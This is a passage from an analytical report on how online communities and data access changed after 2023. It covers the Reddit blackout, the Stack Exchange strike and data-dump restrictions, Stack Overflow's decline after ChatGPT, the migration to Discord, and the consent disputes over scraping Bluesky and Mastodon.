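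Some site owners shut out research crawlers by banning all bots, without mentioning AI. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of leading sites name AI crawlers in a ban and a further 27.2% ban every bot. Zyte sells scraping services, and its second figure looks high next to the 4.0% of popular sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found blocking Google's search crawler. The gap may arise because many sites ban all bots but exempt Google, as Reddit does. Sites rarely give university crawlers the same exemption.

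A researcher who disagreed with a robots.txt file could once ignore it if they thought the public interest justified it. Cloudflare's blocking at the network level is stricter because it removes that choice. Lee and Becker list eleven kinds of bot behaviour, from search and training to price scraping and checking advertisements, and neither archiving nor academic research is among them. Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. It says operators can qualify for verification by identifying themselves honestly and not abusing their access. A university team could do that, but it would still have to fit one of the existing categories.

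Using Common Crawl to estimate how many Slovak sites opt out of AI training gives too low a number, because sites that block its crawler do not appear in its files. Lawenda compared 10,000 random names from the register of all Slovak domains with the domains in Common Crawl's recent files, and the files were missing about a third of the sites that opt out. The error would grow as more sites opted out.

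Research on closure depends on web archives. Longpre and colleagues reconstructed eight years of robots.txt files from the Wayback Machine, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used Common Crawl's copies to follow the changes since 2023. When Fan and colleagues charted when the most affected sites began blocking AI crawlers, they had to leave out The Guardian because the Internet Archive's API no longer supplied its pages.

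## Volunteer communities after closure

Volunteers run the communities whose posts researchers and AI companies want. In June 2023 volunteers on two of the largest sites stopped work in protest against the companies that own them. Reddit's moderators lost their dispute, while those at Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, largely won theirs. Stack Overflow now gets only a tiny fraction of the new questions it got then, and Reddit has grown.

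### The Reddit blackout

Reddit's protest began on 12 June 2023, less than three weeks before the API charges took effect. Moderators can make a subreddit private, which hides it from non-members, and thousands did so for a planned 48 hours. Fortune (2023) reported that only 15 of the 88 most popular subreddits were still visible on the first day. According to Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023), nearly 9,000 subreddits took part that week and more than 4,000 were still private on the Friday. People who followed a search result to a private subreddit could not read the answer.

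The protesters wanted lower charges, so that apps such as Apollo could survive, and better access for blind users, because the official app worked badly with screen readers. Many moderators also used third-party apps to remove spam and abuse, because they found the official app's tools poor, and relied on archives such as Pushshift.

TechTarget's *Reddit pricing API charge explained* reports that Reddit kept API access free for moderation bots and non-commercial accessibility apps, including RedReader and Dystopia. *r/Haskell is going dark*, from a forum for programmers, quotes a post that promised free access for named moderation tools and help if any of them broke. Reddit also said that only about 3% of moderators' actions came through third-party apps. That share may understate how much people depended on the apps, because bots carry out most removals on Reddit. The promise to toolmakers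 has turned out to be temporary, since public access to the API ends in March 2027.

Reddit did not change its prices. Huffman told staff in a memo that "this one will pass". The memo leaked, and *Reddit’s CEO just infuriated his striking moderators* (Morris, 2023) reported that the leak hardened the protesters' resolve. Reddit then wrote to moderators suggesting that it would remove them if they kept their forums closed, according to Platformer's *What we’re learning from the Reddit blackout*. It replaced some of those who refused. At the peak of the protest, people spent about 16% less time on Reddit than usual, according to Android Authority's *Data suggests Reddit protests negatively affected traffic, advertiser engagement* (2023). The apps still shut down on 1 July.

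Moderators could close a subreddit only because Reddit's software let them. In September 2024, Reddit took away most of that power by requiring moderators to get the company's approval before making a public subreddit private. Approval is automatic for communities with fewer than 5,000 members, according to Silicon Republic's *Reddit is making it harder for communities to go private* (2024), but closing communities that small does little to disrupt Reddit.

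### Participation and moderation after the protest

Few users left Reddit. *Reddit Rehab* identified 9,125 people who had posted in the subreddits of six third-party apps, and compared their activity from February to May 2023 with August to November. The number active on an average day fell by 22%, and their comments by 16%. On 30 June, the apps' last day, 331 of them commented for the last time, compared with about six on a normal day. Among those who had threatened to leave, daily activity fell by 45%.

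The paper describes the 22% as users who left for good because of the shutdown, which probably overstates the effect. The study had no comparison group, and at the normal rate of six a day, about 1,100 of the 9,125 would have stopped commenting within six months anyway. The sample also consists of people keen enough to post about an app and omits those who only read.

Activity on Reddit as a whole barely changed. The ten subreddits that these users liked best, r/AskReddit among them, had about 127,200 active commenters a day before the protest and 126,700 after it. Most users of third-party apps evidently found it easier to install the official app than to persuade everyone they talked to on Reddit to move. Reddit had little to lose if the others left, because those apps did not show its advertisements.

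There is much less evidence about moderation. Spam or abuse may have increased after moderators lost their tools, but comment counts do not measure either. Rajamani, in *The Reddit Blackout*, tried to study the blackout's effect on emotional-support subreddits but found gaps in the data. r/Depression had stayed open, and its posts from the 48 hours never mentioned the protest. r/SocialAnxiety had closed, and the download held no posts from those dates. Rajamani could not tell whether people had deleted the posts or the tool could not reach them. Researchers could test whether losing the tools affected moderation by counting the "[removed]" markers in the same subreddits before and after July 2023, and comparing subreddits whose moderators had used the apps heavily with ones whose moderators had not. Reddit does not publish which app a moderator used, so researchers would have to ask the moderators.

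### The Stack Exchange strike and the missing data dump

The dispute at Stack Exchange began over text written by AI. Stack Overflow had banned such answers soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. At the end of May 2023 the company told moderators to stop removing most posts they suspected were written by AI, because detection was unreliable and moderators were punishing innocent people. Moderators replied that they could no longer keep out plausible but wrong answers, and many stopped work on 5 June.

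During the strike, users noticed that the latest "data dump", the site's regular free copy of its posts, had not appeared. The company had quietly switched it off in March. Its chief technology officer, Jody Bailey, said this was to protect the data "from being misused by companies building LLMs", according to DevClass. The strikers added the dump's return to their demands.

According to *The data dump diversion* (2023), management reversed its decision on the data dump within days and said it did not intend to charge or restrict community members. Jeff Atwood, who co-founded Stack Overflow, welcomed the reversal and wrote that "Creative Commons is part of our contract with the community". *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) reports that the strike ended on 2 August, after the company agreed that moderators could remove AI-generated posts.

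The volunteers' victory over the data dump lasted about a year. In July 2024 Stack Overflow put the files behind a login and attached its condition against AI training. The announcement, quoted in *Stack Overflow Changes Data Dump Process* (2024), said one aim was to put "commercial pressure on LLM manufacturers". According to heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, people who download a file must also accept that it is for their own use, and the company reserves the right to refuse future downloads to anyone who passes the data on for training.

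### The conflict with the Creative Commons licence

Stack Exchange posts carry a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA, that already allows commercial reuse with credit. Version 4.0 also forbids anyone who passes the material on from adding terms that restrict what recipients may do with it. Archive Team's *Stack Exchange* page argues that the 2024 conditions break this rule.

Stack Exchange can argue that the licence gives people rights over copies they already have but does not oblige anybody to hand out copies, and that the only penalty it threatens is to refuse the next download. It can also point to its terms of service, in which users separately allow it to use their posts commercially. A court might accept this. But contributors had good reason to feel misled, because many saw the dump as insurance that would let them take the files and start again elsewhere if the company ever mistreated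 the site.

The restriction also does little to stop AI companies, because volunteers download the official files and republish them, as the licence allows. *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) is a 91.6-gigabyte copy on the Internet Archive that anyone can download without agreeing to any terms, so the restriction mainly disadvantages people who do what the company asks.

It is less clear whether the licence restricts training itself. CC BY-SA applies only where copyright law requires permission, so if training is fair use, an AI company does not need the licence and does not have to credit anyone. If training needs permission, the company probably breaks the terms when its chatbot repeats a programmer's solution without naming the programmer. Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, has made this complaint against AI developers.

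Users made the same complaint against the company in May 2024, when Stack Overflow (2024) announced its partnership with OpenAI. In the press release, the company promised credit "to the Stack Overflow community" within ChatGPT, while the licence requires credit to the individual author. Users voted the announcement down to a score of −1,065. Some tried to delete their old answers, and the company stopped them by suspending their accounts. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit* reported that Chandrasekar put the protesters in the "low hundreds" out of 100 million users. That comparison makes the protest look smaller than it was, since most of the 100 million only read the site and the protesters had written for it.

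The irrevocable licence allows Stack Overflow to keep an answer even if its author has changed their mind. It also allows volunteers to keep copying the answers, so the company cannot easily rely on the licence to keep answers while resisting volunteers who copy them. *Save the data dump*, a volunteer's appeal, accuses the company of protecting its revenue while claiming to protect the community. Management had named commercial pressure as a motive, though it said the point was to make AI companies give something back.

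### Stack Overflow's decline

Stack Overflow's own database shows how few people now ask questions there. PPC Land (2026) published the yearly totals, which leave out deleted questions.

| Period | New questions | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,183,926 | Highest annual total |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 | Pandemic |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | ChatGPT released on 30 November |
| 2023 | 788,512 | Strike; data dump paused and restored |
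| 2024 | 398,648 | OpenAI deal; data dump moved behind a login |
| 2025 | 108,981 | |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 | |

People asked 1,442 questions on the site in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, its busiest month. Many more people still read it than ask questions, but its answers are getting older.

The worst years for new questions on Stack Overflow coincide with the company's disputes with its volunteers, but the site never closed its pages to readers or stopped anyone from asking. Programmers don't need the data dump to get help with a broken script, so restricting it could reduce questions only indirectly, if it drove away the people who answer them. Chatbots affect askers directly, by offering an instant reply.

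Neither explains why annual questions had already fallen 39% from their peak before 2022. Newcomers often had a bad reception. PPC Land cites research on 968 of their posts, 49% of which met with obstacles such as closed questions, silence or unexplained downvotes. As the archive grew, more people could also find an existing answer without asking.

An early study isolated the effect of ChatGPT reasonably well. del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less:

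- the Russian version of Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese programming site, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China
- Mathematics and MathOverflow, two sites for university and research mathematics, because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at mathematics

The comparison assumes that without ChatGPT, posting on all five sites would have kept moving in parallel, as it roughly had before. Six months after the release, posting on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than expected from the comparison. The average reduction over the six months was smaller, at 15%, because people took up ChatGPT gradually. Posting fell by similar amounts among beginners and experts. It fell more for widely used programming languages, for which ChatGPT had more text to learn from.

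The data end in May 2023, and users did not start the strike or discover the missing dump until June, so anger over either cannot have caused this decline. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a minimum, because some people in Russia and China accessed ChatGPT anyway. The result covers only the first six months, and the later fall has been far larger.

### Newer measurements

Easy questions on popular subjects have declined most, as would be expected if chatbots were replacing them. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the Python programming language. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss of easy questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow had covered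 heavily. Discontent among volunteers would not explain why these questions declined most. Knowledge at Wharton describes a similar finding by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%.

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compares 26 advice communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where members mostly share photos and projects. From December 2022 to May 2023, posts to the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. The margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than 3.4%.

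Ibrahim and Zaki then ran the same comparison at 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when the true effect was zero. The comparison often produced large effects anyway, because different kinds of community were already growing or shrinking at different rates. Posts in "curiosity" communities such as r/explainlikeimfive fell by 18% after ChatGPT's release, but they had been falling at that rate for at least five years.

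This is a fair warning about all before-and-after studies, including the one by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, whose comparison sites differ from Stack Overflow in several ways. But it does not overturn their result, since annual questions on Stack Overflow have fallen by 92% since 2022, much faster than any earlier trend. AI-written posts might have hidden a fall on Reddit, but Ibrahim and Zaki ran detection software over 274,411 posts and found that the share of such text had risen only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby ones.

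The study provides little evidence about the effect of Reddit's API charges. Its main comparison ends before the charges began, and because they applied to both the advice and hobby communities, comparing the two would not reveal any damage common to both. A later comparison, of 2021–22 with 2024–25, shows advice posts up by 24%, but by then Google had signed its deal with Reddit and changed how its results displayed Reddit threads.

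Reddit may have avoided Stack Overflow's decline because people ask different kinds of questions there. A programmer wants code that works and can test a chatbot's answer in seconds. Someone asking r/legaladvice about a landlord may also want to hear from people who have had similar problems.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

A better test of closure would compare individual users who answer questions. Researchers could match each user who signed the strikers' open letter with one who had answered as often but did not sign. Both groups had the same access to chatbots. If the signatories' answer counts fell faster after June 2023, and again after the dump moved in July 2024, the difference would be a rough measure of how many answers the company lost because of its decisions. The posts are public and carry user numbers, so the data exist.

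If chatbots had only reduced the number of questions, the remaining answerers should have replied sooner. But on the Stack Exchange site for Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run programs, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025 while the typical wait for a first answer grew from 3.35 to 12.83 hours, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). So answerers were leaving as well. Many had left before either ChatGPT or the disputes, since the most experienced users' share of accepted answers dropped from 53.5% in 2020 to 10.9% in 2022.

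The two causes can also reinforce each other. Experts who come for interesting questions leave when there are few, and answers then slow, which sends more people to chatbots. On present evidence, AI is the main reason for Stack Overflow's collapse since 2022. The company's restrictions are at most a minor reason, though they may affect whether anybody would return.

### The move to Discord

Some communities have left the searchable web for chat servers, most often on Discord. This shift began before the disputes of 2023. *Communication in Open-Source Projects* (2018) found that mailing lists were already losing ground to chat systems. About 13% of the GitHub projects it sampled used chat, and only half of the sample had any channel that outsiders could see. During the blackout, some moderators moved their subreddits to Discord or to Lemmy, an open alternative to Reddit.

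Nobody seems to have counted how many communities have moved from forums to Discord. Researchers found 31,673 public servers in Discord's directory, but many of those are for games or friends and never had a forum to leave. The directory does not include private servers. A community may also use Discord for chat and keep its forum for questions.

Newcomers lose the most. A person can find an answer on Stack Overflow by typing an error message into a search engine, and can read it without an account. To find an answer on Discord, they must know that the right server exists, join it, and search through chat where several conversations overlap. If they ask again, a regular has to repeat the explanation, and the next person will not find it either. *The Anatomy of a Successful Student Scrum Team* (2026) summarises research that found useful technical knowledge in Discord conversations, but also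 poor searchability and frequent interruptions. The paper found few large, controlled measurements of how Discord affects software work.

EleutherAI, the research group that compiled The Pile, runs much of its public discussion on Discord, where employees of secretive AI companies sometimes join in. One person interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) called the server a "mostly public environment" and valued it because knowledge should not "stay locked up". However, only people who have joined the server can read its discussions.

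Discord also suits people who want company more than an archive. In *A Party That Never Stops* (2025), young users described previewing a server, watching for a while, then typing, and moving to voice chat as they came to trust the others. One said that on Reddit, by contrast, people reply to a post but are "not really talking to each other". What users write on Discord is also harder for an employer or a stranger to find, and invitation-only servers limit who can read it.

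This privacy is limited because Discord itself holds the messages, and programs can still copy those on public servers in bulk. Communities that left Reddit to escape a company's control are now under Discord's. A server's owner can also delete it, along with years of answers, and Discord has no data dump like Stack Exchange's for members to rebuild it from.

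## Open social networks and the consent of people who post

Mastodon, launched in 2016, and Bluesky, which opened to the general public in 2024, spread control more widely than Reddit or Discord by letting people keep accounts on servers run by different organisations. Outsiders can collect public posts from both networks without paying, which has helped researchers who lost access to Twitter's data a great deal, particularly on Bluesky. But many people who post there object to having their posts copied, and neither network gives them a reliable way to stop it.

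### How the two networks distribute posts

Mastodon is a set of linked servers, each with its own administrator and rules. When someone posts, their server sends a copy to every server where they have a follower, so no server holds everything. In August 2026 mastodon.social, the best-known server, had 3.36 million accounts, about 269,000 of them active in the previous month, and had a record of 121,328 other servers, according to mastodon.help's *Single Instance view* (2026). A researcher who wants a fair sample has to collect from many servers, and Breuer, Waehner and colleagues (2024) point out that the servers have no common terms of service.

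Bluesky began in 2019 as a research project at Twitter and became a separate company in 2021. It distributes posts as follows:

1. A user's posts, likes, follows and blocks go into a repository, a record of everything that person has done, on a personal data server.
2. A relay collects new records from all the servers and merges them into one public stream, the firehose.
3. Bluesky's app reads the firehose to build the pages that people see. Anyone else can read it too, without an account or a key.
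4. If the user deletes a post, the server removes it from the repository and a deletion notice goes out on the firehose. Anyone who saved the post has to act on the notice.

The firehose carries every public post, whereas Twitter's free stream supplied 1%. Researchers can also download repositories, which hold all of a user's posts that have not been deleted, so they can study past events as they could with Twitter's academic API. *A Blue Start* (Smith, Amburg and colleagues, 2025) puts the firehose's volume at roughly 27 gigabytes a day, which would fill a four-terabyte disk in about five months. Bastos's estimate of several terabytes a day is far higher, perhaps because it counts more than the text records.

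This openness still depends partly on one company. Bluesky runs the main relay and hosts most accounts. On 24 October 2026, only 284 of 18,233 new accounts chose an independent host, according to bskycheck's *Bluesky in numbers* (2026). If Bluesky closed its relay, others could run one, but they would need access to the company's servers to see most posts.

### What researchers have collected

For *Politics and polarization on Bluesky* (2025), Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues recorded Bluesky's firehose from December 2024 to May 2025 and collected 1.02 billion posts and 6 billion likes. The same number of posts from X would cost $5.1 million at its late-2026 price, and buying them would take 28 years under its monthly cap.

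Smith and colleagues used the repositories to map who follows whom. They requested records for 36.7 million active accounts, retrieved all but 0.6% of them, and released a dataset of 39.7 million accounts and 2.4 billion follows. The dataset also includes 365,842 "starter packs", lists of accounts that users recommend to newcomers, so researchers can study how such lists shape a network.

Bluesky also publishes its moderation decisions, which other platforms mostly keep private. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) examines 10.6 million labels that the service attached to posts in 2025. The median delay between a post and its label was 7.1 seconds for "porn" and 8.4 days for "rude", which suggests that software handles the first kind and people the second. The researchers also judged 1,000 labelled posts and 1,000 random ones. They agreed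 with 84% of the labels, but in the random sample the service had labelled only 22% of the posts they considered harmful. The 22% is a rough estimate, since a random thousand probably contains few harmful posts and the researchers judged the posts themselves. Getting comparable records from Instagram or TikTok would require an approved request under Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act.

### Who is on Bluesky

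Only 4% of American adults use Bluesky, compared with 21% for X, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025). Its users also lean heavily to the left. Bluesky is used by 8% of Democrats and 1% of Republicans, according to techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025*. *MurkySky* (2025) found that more than 80% of the posts sharing reliable news linked to left-leaning sources. On the most polarised topics that Salloum and colleagues studied, the smaller side made up only 1% to 2% of the users. Bluesky is therefore poorly suited to studying how two large political camps argue, and even less suited to estimating public opinion. Research on how the service itself works, such as the moderation audit, is less affected.

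Activity on Bluesky has also fallen, and the network has replaced Twitter's data access much better than it has replaced Twitter's users. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) relays an estimate that monthly users of the mobile app dropped from 22.1 million in late 2024 to 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026. According to bskycheck's *Bluesky statistics*, Bluesky had 48 million accounts in early December 2026, but only 456,526 of them posted on 24 October, writing about 2.5 million posts. Salloum and colleagues had recorded a daily average of a million people writing 6.2 million posts. The October figures cover a single Saturday, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

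### The dataset of one million posts

On 26 November 2024 Daniel van Strien, a machine learning librarian at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, uploaded one million Bluesky posts from the firehose. The description said they were for machine learning research and experiments. Each post included its author's permanent identifier, which leads to the account. After hundreds of angry replies, he removed the data the next day and apologised for having "violated principles of transparency and consent in data collection", as Silicon Republic's *Bluesky dataset for AI training removed from Hugging Face* (2024) reported. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes profanity and accusations of theft that left AI developers feeling unwelcome on the network.

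The protest persuaded only van Strien, and it made matters worse for the people who had objected. According to 404 Media's *Your Bluesky Posts Are Probably In A Bunch of Datasets Now*, other people soon uploaded sets of 2 million, 8 million and 298 million posts, none of them anonymised, and some did it to taunt the protesters. The compiler of the largest told anyone who disliked being recorded not to post. 404 Media contrasts these with *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024), a research dataset of 235 million anonymised posts that came with instructions for requesting removal.

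### Is posting in public consent to copying?

People who defend such datasets usually reason like this:

1. The post is public.
2. Its author chose to make it public.
3. Therefore anyone may copy it.

The first premise is true of everything in the firehose. The second is also true, but people had few options. According to ATmosphere Report (2025), posts for a limited audience were still a distant plan at Bluesky in March 2025, so someone who did not want to post publicly could only send private messages or stay silent. The conclusion also needs a third premise, that letting people read a post means accepting whatever they do with it. This is more plausible for some posts than for others.

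A stranger who copies a suicide note from a public support forum to alert the emergency services does nothing wrong. A researcher who quotes the note in a paper may expose the person who wrote it or a grieving family, because searching for the exact words often finds the post. *Don't quote me* (Ayers, Caputi and colleagues, 2018) checked public health papers that had analysed tweets. It found that 72% quoted at least one tweet, and that searching for the quotation led to the person who posted it 84% of the time. The person who wrote the note was addressing the forum, probably in great distress, and did not agree to appear in a journal. Analysing many such notes for warning signs, without quoting any, may still be right, but the justification would be that it could save lives at little risk to the people who wrote them, not that they consented.

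An author who deletes a post takes back the choice in the second premise. The argument might justify having copied the post earlier, but not keeping it. Researchers have a reason to keep deleted posts, since missing posts can distort a result, as they did when Küpfer re-collected Kim's violent tweets. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate that users had deleted 20% of all starter packs by January 2025, and only a team that had recorded the firehose could still study those. A reasonable compromise is to keep a deleted post in the totals but discard its text and its author's name.

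A politician's public statements are the easiest posts to justify copying, even after the politician deletes them. Voters' interest in what their representatives said would justify the copy even if the politician objected, so consent matters little here. In 2015, Twitter cut off Politwoops, a project that republished politicians' deleted tweets, but readmitted it months later.

In a dataset of millions, the harm to any one author is usually small, but a copy with identifiers lets a stranger assemble everything a person has written. Asking each author for consent is hardly possible. Two university ethics boards waived consent for *A Blue Start*, which argues that contacting everyone would threaten privacy more than collecting public data did. Its dataset replaces account identifiers with numbers, gives dates without times, and was released on condition that nobody tries to identify the users.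 The paper concedes that a determined person could still identify them, with about as much effort as collecting the data again. These precautions address fears of exposure but not objections to how the data is used, such as for AI training.

The author's role, the risk of identifying them and the reason for copying the post therefore matter more than whether it was public. Neil Brown, an internet lawyer, told 404 Media that published personal data is not "fair game" under the GDPR either.

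Defenders of copying can still reply that everyone knows public posts get copied. Surveys could test whether users do know this. *Bluesky, AI, and the battle for consent on the open web* argues that the problem lies with the whole public web, not with Bluesky's design.

### What people know and accept

Fiesler and Proferes (2018), in *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics*, surveyed 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their views depended heavily on who was doing the research, how they did it, and what it was about. The survey was small, and it predates the disputes over AI, which may well have raised awareness.

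A newer survey, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), asked 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI about AI training. Of the public, 90% opposed letting companies train on public data without the explicit consent of copyright holders, and 4% were in favour. Among the practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. The respondents came from university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and most were European, so the 90% is not an estimate for any country's population. The question also mixes copyright with privacy, and it does not cover academic research. But the public majority is so large that a better sample would probably still show one, and the gap between the groups may help explain why van Strien did not expect the reaction.

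Some people learn that their posts have been used for AI training too late to object. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) quotes someone who had "only just found out" that an AI company had been training on a platform's posts for two years. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) uses the term "reluctant data contributors" for people who would withdraw their data if they were informed and asked. Some of them, including volunteers who moderate online communities, knew their data was being used but had no way to refuse. Neither paper shows how common such people are. Breuer and colleagues describe Mastodon's users as more aware of privacy and less accepting of data use than people on other networks, and note that at least one research article had to be withdrawn for unlawfully publishing Mastodon users' data.

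### Mastodon's ban and Bluesky's settings

In June 2025 Mastodon, the organisation that develops the software, announced new terms for the two servers it runs. The terms would have prohibited scraping for purposes such as "archival or large language model (LLM) training", according to Connected Places' *Fediverse Report*. Users objected to other clauses, including a licence to their posts that would continue after deletion, and Mastodon put the terms on hold (Mastodon, 2025). A rewritten version took effect on 31 August 2026. *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* (Kollmann, 2026) explains the new rules on ownership and on sharing posts between servers, but does not mention AI.

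The terms apply only to the two servers, but posts are copied to followers' servers, which have their own rules, and a scraper can collect the posts there. The 2025 version would have barred archivists as well as AI companies, although a user might welcome one and not the other.

In March 2025 Bluesky proposed "user intents", settings that would let each person choose whether to allow their posts to be used for generative AI, bulk datasets, public archiving, and bridging, which means carrying posts over to other networks. The choices would apply to the whole account and start as "undefined", leaving anyone who wants the data to decide what that means, according to Fediverse Report. Like USENET's X-No-Archive line, the setting would be a request. The proposal compares it to robots.txt and says it "does carry ethical weight, but is not legally enforceable", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *Bluesky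 users debate plans around user data and AI training*. Some users saw the proposal as a retreat from the company's promise not to train AI on their posts. Jay Graber, then Bluesky's chief executive, replied that AI companies were already scraping the network, according to Slashdot's *BlueSky Proposes 'New Standard' When Scraping Data for AI Training*.

The "undefined" default could matter more than the four choices. If Bluesky's users behaved like the website owners studied by Lawenda, of whom at most 2.1% switched on an opt-out, only about a million of the 48 million accounts would record a refusal. A developer could take the rest to be indifferent, although the survey answers suggest they are not. Setting every default to "no" would better match those answers on AI, but it would also turn away archivists and researchers on behalf of people who had never considered them. Defaults that refuse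 AI training but permit archiving would fit the evidence better.

The categories are also broad. The developer ngerakines points out that someone may accept a chatbot quoting their post in an answer but oppose training on it, and the proposal has one setting for both. The "bulk datasets" category also applies to sociologists and advertising firms alike. At least one small service, the jobs site atwork.place, has planned to honour the archiving choice by marking pages with a request that archives not keep them.

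### Control for the people who post

Bluesky's openness makes it hard to enforce a user's refusal of consent. Its developer guidelines require services to provide a way to delete content at a user's request, but someone who has already stored 298 million posts can easily ignore that rule. Closing a platform's data makes enforcement easier, as with Reddit's deletion rule for its licensees, but it lets the platform decide for its users. Reddit sells their posts for AI training, which many users may oppose, and turns away researchers, even though many might accept their requests.

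Dataset hosts could enforce some rules for data from open networks. Hugging Face, for instance, could require anyone who uploads social media posts to strip identifiers and regularly remove posts that users have since deleted. This would not affect private copies, but it would make the most convenient copies less harmful.

*From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes that assemblies of users and non-users decide together how companies may reuse social media data. In its worked example, an assembly hears evidence and refuses to let companies train image generators on old uploads, because the people who agreed to the terms could not have foreseen that use. Companies could ask a new assembly about newer images, and it could allow some kinds and not others. An assembly can also represent people who appear in other users' photographs and never accepted any terms. It could approve health research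 but reject commercial AI training, a choice most platforms never offer their users. Its decisions would also bind people who voted the other way, and they would work only where a company controls the data, as Reddit does. Bluesky could not enforce a decision against a stranger who records its firehose.

Bluesky's planned private sharing would protect posts that people want to keep from all strangers better than any stated preference could. Someone could discuss an illness with a chosen group without sending the conversation through the public stream. Researchers could not see those conversations either, unless the members agreed to share them.
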